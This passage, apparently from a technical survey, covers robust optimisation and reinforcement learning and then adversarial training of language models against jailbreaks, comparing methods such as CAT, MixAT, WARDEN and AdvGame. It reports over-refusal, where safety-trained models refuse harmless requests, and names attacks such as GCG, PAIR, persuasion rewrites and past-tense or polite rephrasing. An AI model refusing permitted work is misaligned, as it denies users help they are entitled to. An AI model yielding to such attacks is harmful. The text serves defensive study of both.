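worst-case expected loss = min over τ > 0 of { τ·r + τ·ln E[ exp(ℓ/τ) ] },

where E is the expectation under the training distribution. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the dual from a general formula for the divergence. Researchers call τ the temperature.

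Suppose three equally common examples have losses of 1, 2 and 6, with a mean of 3.

| Temperature | Share of loss 1 | Share of loss 2 | Share of loss 6 | Worst-case expected loss | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 98% | 5.90 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 27% | 29% | 44% | 3.49 | 0.025 |

A larger radius corresponds to a lower temperature. Once the radius reaches ln 3, or about 1.10, the worst distribution can put all its weight on the third example, and the objective becomes the maximum.

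Training multiplies each example's gradient by its share. At a temperature of 1, the first two examples have almost no effect unless their gradients are far larger than the third's, so swamping can occur here too. The effect of a fixed temperature also depends on the units of the loss, as the effect of the mixing weight does. If the developer multiplied every loss by ten, a temperature of 10 would produce the shares in the first row. A fixed radius avoids this problem because the temperature that solves the dual scales with the losses, which leaves the shares unchanged.

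For a small radius, the worst-case expected loss is close to the mean plus √(2r · variance). At r = 0.025, this approximation gives 3.48 for the three losses, and the exact value is 3.49. A small KL set therefore acts much like a penalty on the standard deviation, similar to the one HC-RLHF adds to its cost constraint.

### CVaR as a worst case over distributions

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is also a worst case of this kind. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as in training. For the ten equally likely costs in the section on CVaR, with α = 0.2, each run can have a probability of at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The worst distribution assigns probability 0.5 to each of the two runs with the highest costs, 8 and 20, and zero to the rest. Its expected cost is 14, the same as the CVaR.

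Mixing the mean with CVaR sets a minimum probability for each outcome. For the mixture (1 − w) · mean + w · CVaR, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives this minimum as (1 − w) times the outcome's original probability and the maximum as (1 − w + w/α) times it. With w = 0.5 and α = 0.2, each run has a probability between 0.05 and 0.3, and the worst distribution within these limits has the weights given earlier for this mixture. The mixture is therefore itself a worst-case objective, in which the adversary must give some probability to the ordinary outcomes.

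The two sets treat rare outcomes differently. In the earlier example, a chatbot gave many mild responses with a cost of 1, and one response in 100,000 was severe, with a cost of 1,000. The mild responses outweighed the severe one in CVaR at α = 0.1. A KL set of radius 0.1 can raise the severe response's probability to about 1.6%, more than 1,500 times the original. The severe response then contributes about 16 to the expected cost, and the mild ones contribute about 0.1.

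This makes a KL set more suitable for rare catastrophes in principle, but the developer still has to find them. Reweighting a sample can't add a response that the sample lacks, and if one severe response does appear, it can dominate the update. Developers can also define the set over mixtures of known groups (covered in a later section) or apply DRO to attacks on language models, as the method WARDEN does (covered in the next section).

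### Robust Markov decision processes

For an agent that acts over many steps, the uncertainty usually concerns the transition probabilities. In the mid-2000s Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed how to plan for the worst of them one step at a time. In terms of rewards, their robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·V(s′) }.

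V(s) is the best total reward the agent can guarantee from state s. The set P(s, a) contains the possible distributions of the next state s′ after action a, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. An algorithm can solve either equation by starting from any guess for V and applying the equation repeatedly, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

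The equation assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary, often called nature, can choose the worst transition separately for every state and action. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross ten streets while the wind blows steadily from either the east or the west. An east wind delays it by a minute on each of the first five streets, and a west wind does the same on each of the other five, so the worst case is a five-minute delay. A rectangular set lets the wind change direction halfway, so the robot plans for a ten-minute delay.

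The extra caution of dynamic CVaR, described earlier, has the same cause. CVaR is a worst case over distributions, so applying it repeatedly can multiply the probability of a bad transition by up to 1/α at every step.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the weaker assumptions that researchers have proposed. Under s-rectangularity, nature chooses transitions separately for each state but not for each action. Under r-rectangularity, all transitions are mixtures of r shared distributions, and nature chooses those distributions. Efficient algorithms exist for both, but Grand-Clément proves that some form of rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption that lets step-by-step planning find the best policy.

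Without it, the problem quickly becomes intractable. Kitamura and colleagues give an example with only three states, two actions and two possible environments. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1 and another has 0.505, yet every small change to the second policy makes it worse. Gradient descent that starts at the second policy with a small step size η never changes any action probability by more than 3η. This example refuted earlier proofs that gradient descent always reaches the best robust policy. They also proved that finding even an approximately best policy is NP-hard for a finite list of environments. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that finding the best policy that doesn't randomise is NP-hard, and that searches over randomised policies can get stuck at poor local minima.

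Gradient descent can get trapped when two environments are equally bad for the current policy but call for opposite changes. One way to avoid this is to replace the hard limit on how far the worst-case environment can diverge from the training environment with a penalty on that divergence. Each policy then has a single worst environment, in which the probability of a next state grows exponentially with the future cost from that state, as in the KL dual. Kitamura and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the best policy for this penalised objective. However, it is a different objective from protecting against a definite list of environments, which some developers may want.

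### The contamination model

The simplest ambiguity set for transitions is the contamination model. Nature follows the training environment with probability 1 − R and does whatever it likes with probability R. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for systems exposed to random faults, attacks and outliers in the data. The value of the next state in the Bellman equation becomes

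(1 − R) · (expected value in the training environment) + R · (value of the worst state).

This is the weighted sum from the first section, with R as the mixing weight. If the expected value is 9.5 and the worst state has a value of −100, the result is 4.025 at R = 0.05 and −1.45 at R = 0.1.

The weight applies at every step, so its effect compounds. At R = 0.05, the probability that nature does not interfere in any of twenty consecutive steps is only 36%, so a weight that looks small can dominate a long task.

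*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) turns the formula into a version of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for every state and action. After each observed step, the agent updates one entry using 1 − R times the value of the state it reached and R times the worst value in its table. The algorithm doesn't need the transition probabilities, uses no more memory than ordinary Q-learning, and converges at the same rate up to a constant factor. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this method.

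However, nature can send the agent to the worst state from anywhere, so the second term is the same for every action. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) points out that this term doesn't depend on the policy. In a task without an end, the best policy under contamination is therefore the one that ordinary training would find with a discount factor of γ(1 − R) instead of γ. With γ at 0.99 and R at 0.05, the new discount factor is about 0.94, and the agent looks roughly 17 steps ahead instead of 100. Contamination thus makes the agent more short-sighted without making it more careful about which actions are dangerous.

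Suppose a robot can take a short route past a staircase, with an expected value of 9.5, or a long route, with an expected value of 6. Falling down the stairs has a value of −100. The last two columns assume that nature can only send the robot to places it could reach from its chosen route. The worst outcome on the long route has a value of 2.

| R | Short route, any state | Long route, any state | Short route, reachable states | Long route, reachable states |
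|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 6 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 4.025 | 0.7 | 4.025 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | −1.45 | −4.6 | −1.45 | 5.6 |

With the standard set, the robot chooses the stairs at every R in the table, because it could apparently fall down them from either route. With the restricted set, it switches to the long route once R exceeds about 3.3%. Wang and Zou found that robust Q-learning earned much more than ordinary Q-learning when the training environment was inaccurate, but in principle a lower discount factor could have had the same effect. A developer who wants an agent to be cautious about particular actions needs a set that reflects what can go wrong after each of them.

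*Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used a set of this kind in an experiment with a robot that collects empty cans. The robot can search for cans or wait, and only the outcome of searching is uncertain. In training, both probabilities that govern a search were 0.5. When its battery was low, the ordinary agent searched and the robust agent waited. The researchers then measured each policy's worst performance as they allowed the probabilities to move further from 0.5. The ordinary agent received more reward while the changes were small, but its reward fell quickly as they grew, and the robust agent overtook it.

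### Training against a learned adversary

The methods above need a table of states or a simple formula for the worst transition, and robots with many joints offer neither. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a second agent, an adversary that pushes on chosen parts of a simulated robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. The robot's policy trains for several updates while the adversary's stays fixed, and then the adversary's trains while the robot's stays fixed. If the adversary never changed, the robot could learn to exploit patterns in its pushes.

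The limit on the adversary's force works like the radius. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, while an adversary strong enough to knock the robot over every time leaves it nothing to learn from. Pinto and colleagues motivate their method with CVaR and suggest that a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller tail. The correspondence is loose because CVaR only gives more weight to existing outcomes, whereas a push can cause falls that would never occur in the original simulation.

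The table gives the total reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbed the robot.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |
| Hopper | 3,614 ± 2 | 3,590 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2 | 354 ± 2 |

The adversary raised the undisturbed reward by 7% and 8% on the first two robots and lowered it by about 1% on the others. Averaged across 50 training runs per task, the undisturbed reward was higher with the adversary on all four. For the can-collecting robot, by contrast, caution lowered the reward in the training environment. The difference may arise because pushes expose the agent to a wider range of positions, which helps it learn to move at all.

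Pinto and colleagues also changed the robots' mass and the friction of the ground after training. Policies trained with an adversary earned more reward than those trained without one in most combinations tested, even though neither quantity had varied in training. They also performed better against a new adversary trained to attack the finished policy. That test resembles the training conditions, so the mass and friction results are better evidence of general robustness.

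Later work has concentrated on controlling the adversary. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that the adversary can learn faster than the robot, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. It therefore uses an objective based on the ratio of cost to disturbance, so the adversary gains from pushing harder only if the cost rises by a larger proportion than the disturbance. It tests the resulting controllers against external forces and a mismatch in mass, and compares them with a baseline trained without an adversary in randomly varied environments.

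*LiRA* (2024) adjusts the adversary's strength automatically. In its experiments, the disturbance stayed weak for the first half of training, while the robot learned basic movements, and grew stronger later. CeSoR's gradual reduction of α produces a similar progression. A real walking robot trained with LiRA responded to strong pushes by relaxing its joints and stepping in the direction of the push.

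A single adversary may also find only one weakness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains a group of adversaries and tests each finished policy with no disturbance, with random noise in its actions, and against an adversary trained to defeat it. Pinto's method performed fairly well under random noise, but training against the group gave more protection against the specialised adversary. The best version updated only the few most damaging adversaries in each round. Updating all of them gave poor results, even against the strongest adversary in the policy's own training group.

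None of these adversaries provides a guarantee, because a learned adversary, like an attack on an image classifier, can miss the worst disturbance. The score it produces is therefore an optimistic estimate of the true worst case.

### What robustness costs in samples

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that whether planning for many environments requires more data than planning for one depends on the shape of the ambiguity set. They studied how many samples an algorithm needs to get within ε of the best worst-case value, assuming rectangularity and a simulator of the training environment that can produce a sample for any state and action on request.

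With S states and A actions, ordinary reinforcement learning needs about

S·A / ( (1 − γ)³·ε² )

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. The researchers compared this with two kinds of set. Total variation measures how much probability nature may move from some next states to others. The chi-squared divergence squares the change in each probability and divides it by the original probability. With γ at 0.99, their formulas give the following requirements.

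| Ambiguity set | Radius | Samples compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 or less | About the same |
| Total variation | 0.1 | About a tenth |
| Total variation | 0.5 | About a fiftieth |
| Chi-squared | About 1 | About 100 times as many |

Learning under total variation takes fewer samples for the same reason that the contamination model is short-sighted. Nature can move a fixed share of probability to the worst state from anywhere, so at a radius of 0.1 the agent's current state matters for only about ten steps instead of a hundred, which leaves less to learn. A contamination set with a given R fits inside the total variation set of radius R, so the total variation model is at least as cautious. Shi and colleagues conclude that robustness in this case has almost no downside, but they measure only the number of samples. A policy that needs less data because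 it looks less far ahead may still perform worse in the training environment.

A chi-squared uncertainty set makes rare transitions important. At a radius of 1, nature can raise the probability of a transition from one in 10,000 to about one in 100, so the agent has to know whether that transition exists and roughly how likely it is. A thousand samples of the action would miss it 90% of the time. A total variation set avoids this problem because nature can move probability to any state, including states the agent has never seen the action lead to.

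For the chi-squared set, Shi and colleagues proved upper and lower limits on the number of samples needed, but these match only at a radius of about 1. At other radii they can differ by a power of 1/(1 − γ), so the exact number needed is unknown. For very large radii, the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the radius.

### When reward and cost have different worst environments

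Developers may want a policy that meets a safety limit in every plausible environment and performs well in the worst of them. Let f(π) be the policy's worst-case task cost, such as travel time, and h(π) the amount by which its worst-case safety cost exceeds the limit. The Lagrangian method described earlier would minimise f(π) + λ·h(π).

With only one environment, minimizing this sum is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the agent can add λ times the safety cost to the task cost at every step. With several environments, f and h may come from different ones. For a self-driving car, the longest delays might occur in heavy traffic and the most collisions on an empty, icy road. In that case, no single environment produces the sum, and the usual guarantees for policy gradients no longer apply.

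In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) show how this can stall training. Their example has two environments and two actions, and the current policy always takes the second action. Switching to the first would lower the task cost in one environment and raise the safety cost in the other. With λ = 1, the gradients of these two costs add up to the same value for both actions in every state, so training leaves the policy unchanged, even though always taking the first action would give a lower total cost. A slight change to the example makes the stalled policy a true local minimum, so training that starts from nearby policies moves toward it.

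Such examples exist for every discount factor γ. The shortfall can be at least 3γ/16 of the largest possible total cost, or about 17% when γ is 0.9. Adjusting λ may not help, because the trap can occur even at the λ that solves the Lagrangian problem.

The proposed remedy, the epigraph form, never adds the two gradients. The algorithm picks a target y for the task cost and trains the policy to minimise

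max( f(π) − y, h(π) ).

Each update follows the gradient of whichever term is larger. If training brings both terms to zero or below, some policy meets the target y and the safety limit, so the algorithm lowers y. Otherwise it raises y. The search range halves each round, so if the task cost is between 0 and 10, ten rounds locate the best target to within about 0.01. But each round is a complete training run, which would take a lot of compute for a large model.

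In tests on small, randomly generated environments with five safety limits, the method quickly found policies that met the limits at a low task cost. It did so in all three settings: five separate environments, a rectangular KL set, and a single environment. The Lagrangian method and a version that averaged its policies each failed to meet the limits in at least one setting.

The original paper also claimed to prove that the method always finds a nearly optimal policy, but an erratum now states that the proof is wrong. Choosing one gradient at a time avoids adding gradients that cancel, but when the two terms are equal, one step can lower the first and raise the second, and the next can do the opposite. The policy then stays near the same point, as in the three-state example above. In their 2026 paper, Kitamura and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal policy for these problems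 is NP-hard, even with rectangular transitions. Deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is also NP-hard. The epigraph form is therefore a heuristic that worked in small experiments.

The difficulty depends on the agent acting over several steps. Suppose a chatbot answers one prompt at a time and the only uncertainty is which prompts users will send. For any given mix of prompts, the expected cost is a linear function of the response probabilities. The worst case of several linear functions is convex, and so is a weighted sum of such worst cases. Therefore, if the gradients cancel, the policy is the best one for that λ, at least when training can adjust every response probability freely. This guarantee does not extend to an agent that browses the web or writes software over many turns.

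### Uncertainty about the objective

The objective may be wrong even when the model of the environment is right. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore train a policy against the worst objective in a set instead of the worst transitions. Their framework covers any objective that depends on how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, including nonlinear ones such as how thoroughly it explores. In each round, an adversary adjusts the objective's parameters to make the policy's score as bad as possible, and the policy then learns to score better under those parameters.

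If the adversary's problem has a single peak, this alternation converges to a point where small changes to the policy no longer help. If it has several peaks, the adversary may jump between them and the policy may cycle. For that case, the researchers add a penalty for moving far from the previous round's solution and take a trial step before every real one, much as in the optimistic primal-dual method. They tested this version on an artificial exploration task with ten states and five actions, where it converged as expected.

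Constrained training is a special case of the framework in which the adversary's parameter is the Lagrange multiplier. The researchers used this case for their test on a language model. They trained Pythia-70M on prompts from the Safe RLHF data, used existing models to score helpfulness and harm, and kept the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum. The constraint was that the mean cost should not exceed zero. For each batch, they updated the multiplier ten times, each time adding 0.5 times the mean cost. A mean cost of 2 would therefore raise the multiplier by 10 in one batch, unless it reached the maximum first.

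Over five runs, the combined objective fell steadily and then levelled off. This is weak evidence of safety or robustness. The objective is the negated helpfulness score plus a multiplier, λ, times the cost, so it can fall because the responses improve or because λ shrinks. The researchers did not report helpfulness and harm separately, or test the model with a different measure of either. The convergence proof doesn't cover the experiment, because it requires an objective that curves downwards in the adversary's parameter, and a Lagrangian is linear in λ. In practice, the experiment was ordinary training under a limit on expected cost, with unusually fast updates to the multiplier.

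## Adversarial training of language models with a helpfulness loss

Giving more weight to bad responses does nothing about prompts that never come up in training. Adversarial training searches for such prompts by attacking the model at every training step, as it does for image classifiers. But a chatbot that refuses every request has a nearly perfect adversarial loss, so developers add a second loss that rewards helpful answers.

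### The combined objective

The usual objective comes from R2D2, a method that Mazeika and others published in 2024. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, build on it. Leaving out the weights, training minimises

E[ log π(ŷ | x + δ) − log π(y | x + δ) ] − E[ log π(v | u) ].

The first expectation is over harmful requests x, each with a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y. The attack is the change δ that makes ŷ most probable. The "away" loss, log π(ŷ | x + δ), falls as the harmful reply becomes less probable, and the "toward" loss, −log π(y | x + δ), falls as the safe reply becomes more probable. The second expectation is the utility loss, which involves no attack and is taken over ordinary conversations in which v is a good answer to prompt u.

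The objective therefore takes the worst case over changes to each harmful request, averages over requests, and adds a plain average for helpfulness.

In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, every example in the adversarial part of training had the same safe reply, "Sorry, I can't do that." A model trained on that part alone can do just as well by refusing everything as by learning which requests are harmful. The utility loss penalizes refusing ordinary prompts. If a model refuses them 99.9% of the time, each good answer becomes about a thousand times less probable, which adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the loss for that conversation.

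However, the utility data mainly preserve helpfulness on prompts that resemble them. The harmful requests used for training were mostly blunt commands, and a model trained with R2D2 partly learned to refuse that style of sentence. It refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if the user began with "Could you please". It also complied with polite requests for bomb-making instructions.

### Continuous adversarial training

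R2D2 attacks a request by using an algorithm called GCG to search for a string of tokens to append to it. Each attack takes about 2,570 passes through the model. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, instead changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change by any small amount, so the attack can follow the gradient, as PGD does with pixels. Ten steps of this attack take 20 passes, and a whole CAT run took about 700 times fewer passes than an R2D2 run.

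Most of the altered embeddings don't correspond to real text, but training on them still gave some protection against real prompts. On Mistral-7B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%. The success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, fell only from 90% to 77.5%.

CAT gives the utility loss a weight of 1 and the away and toward losses 0.5 each, and uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. Even so, the away loss tended to dominate in early experiments. It has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing it by making a reply it would never give even less likely. Models that reduced it too far stopped answering harmless requests.

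The researchers therefore added cut-offs, at −5 for the away loss and 0.5 for the toward loss, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.7% and 61%. Beyond the cut-off, any further improvement counts only a thousandth as much. (The inequality in the published formula seems to be reversed, which would weaken each loss before the cut-off instead.)

### A preference loss without utility data

CAPO, the researchers' other method, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a reference model π_ref, the same model before adversarial training, through the quantity

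h = log[ π(y | x + δ) / π_ref(y | x) ] − log[ π(ŷ | x + δ) / π_ref(ŷ | x) ],

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β at 0.25, the target for h is 2. The odds of a refusal over the harmful reply, under attack, should then be e², or about 7.4, times the reference model's odds without an attack. The loss rises again if h goes past the target, so the model gains nothing by pushing the harmful reply's probability down forever.

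Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the comparison with the reference model keeps models trained with CAPO from refusing everything. The original Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of a set of simple harmless queries, the CAPO version 90%, and the CAT version 65%. The PAIR attack succeeded 40% of the time against both the original and the CAT version, but never against the CAPO version. However, CAPO uses the reference model only on harmful requests, so its loss does not directly protect the answers to harmless ones.

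### Measuring over-refusal

Many standard benchmarks miss over-refusal because researchers run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message. A model can refuse in conversation and still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked their 5,700 MMLU exam questions with the template, Zephyr-7B refused none, the version trained with CAT refused 217, and the version trained with R2D2 refused 308.

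They also wrote the 40 simple queries mentioned above, called Harmless, in the same commanding style as the harmful training requests. XSTest is a harder test, with 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process. *MixAT* (2025), which introduced a later training method, reports that the CAT version of Zephyr-7B answered 97.5% of the Harmless queries but only 50.8% of XSTest. The original model answered 98.8% of XSTest.

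Adversarial training can also lower the quality of a model's answers. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with CAT and had a judge model compare their answers with those of an older model. Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 91% to 16%, Llama-3.1-8B's from 86% to 46%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91% to 77%.

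Fu and Wang's own method lowers the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 and adds a penalty on the embedding matrix. It raised Vicuna-7B's win rate from 37% to 65%, though somewhat more attacks succeeded, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate further, to 30%. Because they made both changes together, it is hard to tell which one helped Vicuna. Making the penalty five times as strong had no consistent effect on the win rate, so the lower weight may account for much of Vicuna's improvement.

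### Adding paraphrases to the attack

MixAT keeps CAT's loss but widens the set of attacks. For about half of the batches, it first rewrites the harmful requests with persuasion techniques, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten versions. The other batches use the original wording. The paper's parameter α sets the share of rewritten batches, not the balance between safety and helpfulness.

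The MixAT researchers counted a harmful behaviour as a failure if at least one of their attacks succeeded.

| Model and training | At least one attack succeeded | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% |
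| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT | 15.0% | 40.4% |

MixAT was far more robust than CAT on all three models, but on two of them it refused harmless requests even more often. The embedding attack was essential to this robustness. Training on paraphrases alone kept Zephyr-7B's XSTest score at 94.0%, but at least one attack succeeded for 77.5% of behaviours.

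Some of these numbers are very noisy. Three MixAT runs on Zephyr-7B that differed only in their random seed answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of XSTest, although all three had the same 12.5% failure rate under attack. Three rounds of attacks on a single CAT model succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of behaviours.

The balance between robustness and utility can also change after training. *MixAT* multiplied the weight changes that Zephyr-7B learned by a constant. The model kept good robustness and lost little utility when the constant was between 0.5 and 1, but it increasingly refused harmless requests when the constant was above 1.

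### Reweighting the hardest attacks

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the adversarial loss over harmful requests, so a few requests that still break the model may have little influence. WARDEN, which Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, introduced in May 2026, replaces this average with the worst-case expected loss over a KL ambiguity set. With the dual from the previous section, the objective becomes

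λ·r + (λ + κ) · ln E[ exp( ℓ / (λ + κ) ) ] + utility loss.

Here ℓ is the loss on one harmful request after the attack, r is the radius, and λ + κ is the temperature. The small constant κ keeps the temperature above zero. The utility loss is still an ordinary average, except in CAPO, which has no utility loss.

At each training step, WARDEN attacks the requests exactly as the original method would and computes their losses, then updates λ and reweights the requests. One version updates λ by gradient descent. The other solves for the best λ on every batch, which is quick because the objective is convex in λ.

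The radius was often a fairly modest 0.1. In a batch of 64 harmful requests, this limits any single request to about 10% of the weight, compared with 1.6% under a plain average. But requests with high losses also tend to have large gradients, so emphasising them can strengthen the overall push towards refusal.

The table gives the average success rate of four types of attack (plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG) and the score on the 40 Harmless queries.

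| Model and training | Average attack success | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO with WARDEN, λ solved | 12.13% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO with WARDEN, λ solved | 20.63% | 95.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT with WARDEN, λ learned | 0% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT with WARDEN, λ solved | 4.50% | 100% |

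The Mistral-7B result is the most convincing. Attack success fell by more than half, and the model refused only one more harmless query than before. On Zephyr-7B, attack success fell by nearly half, but the number of harmless queries the model answered also fell, from 39 of 40 to 19. Zhang and colleagues discuss over-refusal on Llama-3-8B, where the drop was smaller, but not on Zephyr-7B.

The evaluation used 40 harmful behaviours, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points of an attack's success rate. On Llama-3-8B, the fall from 6.25% to 0% came from one plain request and nine GCG attacks that no longer worked, but the model also refused 14 of the 40 harmless queries. Even a score of 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

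WARDEN also worked well when combined with MixAT. On Llama-3-8B, average attack success fell from 3.1% to 1.25%, and the Harmless score rose from 90% to 100%. But the Harmless queries are easy, and the results with CAT suggest that a model can answer nearly all of them and still refuse half of XSTest.

### Fixed and adaptive λ

Zhang and colleagues compared ways of setting λ on Mistral-7B with CAPO. Average attack success was 53.6% with λ fixed at 5, 36.9% when training adjusted λ from a starting value of 5, and 20.6% when the algorithm solved for λ on every batch. Plain CAPO, which does no reweighting, had 44.12%, so reweighting with a badly chosen λ was worse than not reweighting.

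A fixed temperature of about 5 makes the weights more equal as training reduces the losses. The solved λ falls with the losses, and in the experiments it quickly dropped to small values.

The middle result is harder to explain. Under the published update rule, one step can lower λ by at most λ's learning rate times the radius. With the settings listed for this model, that is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, so λ would fall by less than 0.04 over the 360 steps of the original CAPO schedule. Unless the code takes larger steps than the formula implies, the "learned" λ was almost the same as the fixed one, and the 17-point difference in results must have another cause, such as chance.

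The radius also needs tuning. Attack success was lowest at about 0.1 and rose at larger values, perhaps because training then concentrated on too few requests.

### Generating new harmful prompts

Models that resist optimised attacks may still answer a harmful request when a user translates it or puts it in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces distributional adversarial training (DAT), which expands the set of harmful requests used in training.

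DAT starts with harmful replies and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document, to write prompts that would naturally lead to them. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 most effective. They then trained the model on these prompts with CAT's embedding attack.

They also changed the utility term. The original CAT trains the model to imitate the answers in a set of conversations, whereas DAT penalises the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary prompts, so the model can keep its own way of answering. They also removed the loss cut-offs, which improved robustness. They made both changes to the CAT baseline too, so these do not explain DAT's lead.

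The evaluation used 100 harmful behaviours and five attacks, one of which tried prompts from the diffusion model.

| Model and training | At least one attack succeeded | Diffusion prompts succeeded | XSTest score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100% | 98% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT with GCG | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
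| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 36% | 32% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100% | 99% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 93% | 92% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG | 75% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 18% | 14% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

On Llama-3-8B, DAT was much more robust than CAT with the same XSTest score. But nearly all of this advantage came from the diffusion prompts, and DAT had trained on prompts of the same kind. Against GCG, DAT was slightly worse than CAT, with an attack success rate of 8% compared with 4%. The diffusion prompts are still a fair test in one respect, because they are fluent and can work on many models.

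Raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of diffusion prompts on Llama-3-8B from 54% to 22%, while the XSTest score stayed at about 40%. The embedding attack was also necessary. Without it, diffusion prompts succeeded only 23% of the time, but an attack that randomly scrambles words and capital letters succeeded on 88% of behaviours.

The XSTest scores of Hu and colleagues are not comparable with those in the MixAT experiments. The undefended Llama-3-8B scores 66.0% in one set and 98.0% in the other, so the two groups must have graded the test differently.

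### Training against an attacker model

In all these methods, the attacks are designed only to elicit harmful answers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, which also attacks helpfulness. The researchers, most of them at Meta, first released the work in December 2025.

AdvGame trains two language models together, an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender writes two responses, and a judge model picks the more helpful one if the request is harmless, or the one that better steers the user towards safe, related information if it is harmful. The defender then learns from the pair with a form of DPO. The attacker learns in a similar way to make the defender answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.

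The attacker's goal is not the exact opposite of the defender's. If it were, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good way to deflect a harmful request.

A single loss covers both helpfulness and safety here, so the balance between them depends on the judge and on the mix of harmless and harmful requests in the training data, rather than on a separate weight.

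| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attack success | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak attack success | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| PAIR attack success | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| GCG attack success | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| WildJailbreak compliance | 100% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
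| XSTest compliance | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| Arena-Hard (answer quality) | 55.5 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| MMLU | 71.8% | 71.8% | 69.3% | 69.1% |

The first two rows use fixed sets of adversarial prompts, while PAIR and GCG attacked each finished model directly. GCG remained more effective than PAIR. This is unsurprising because GCG produces unreadable strings, whereas the attacker in training had to write natural language.

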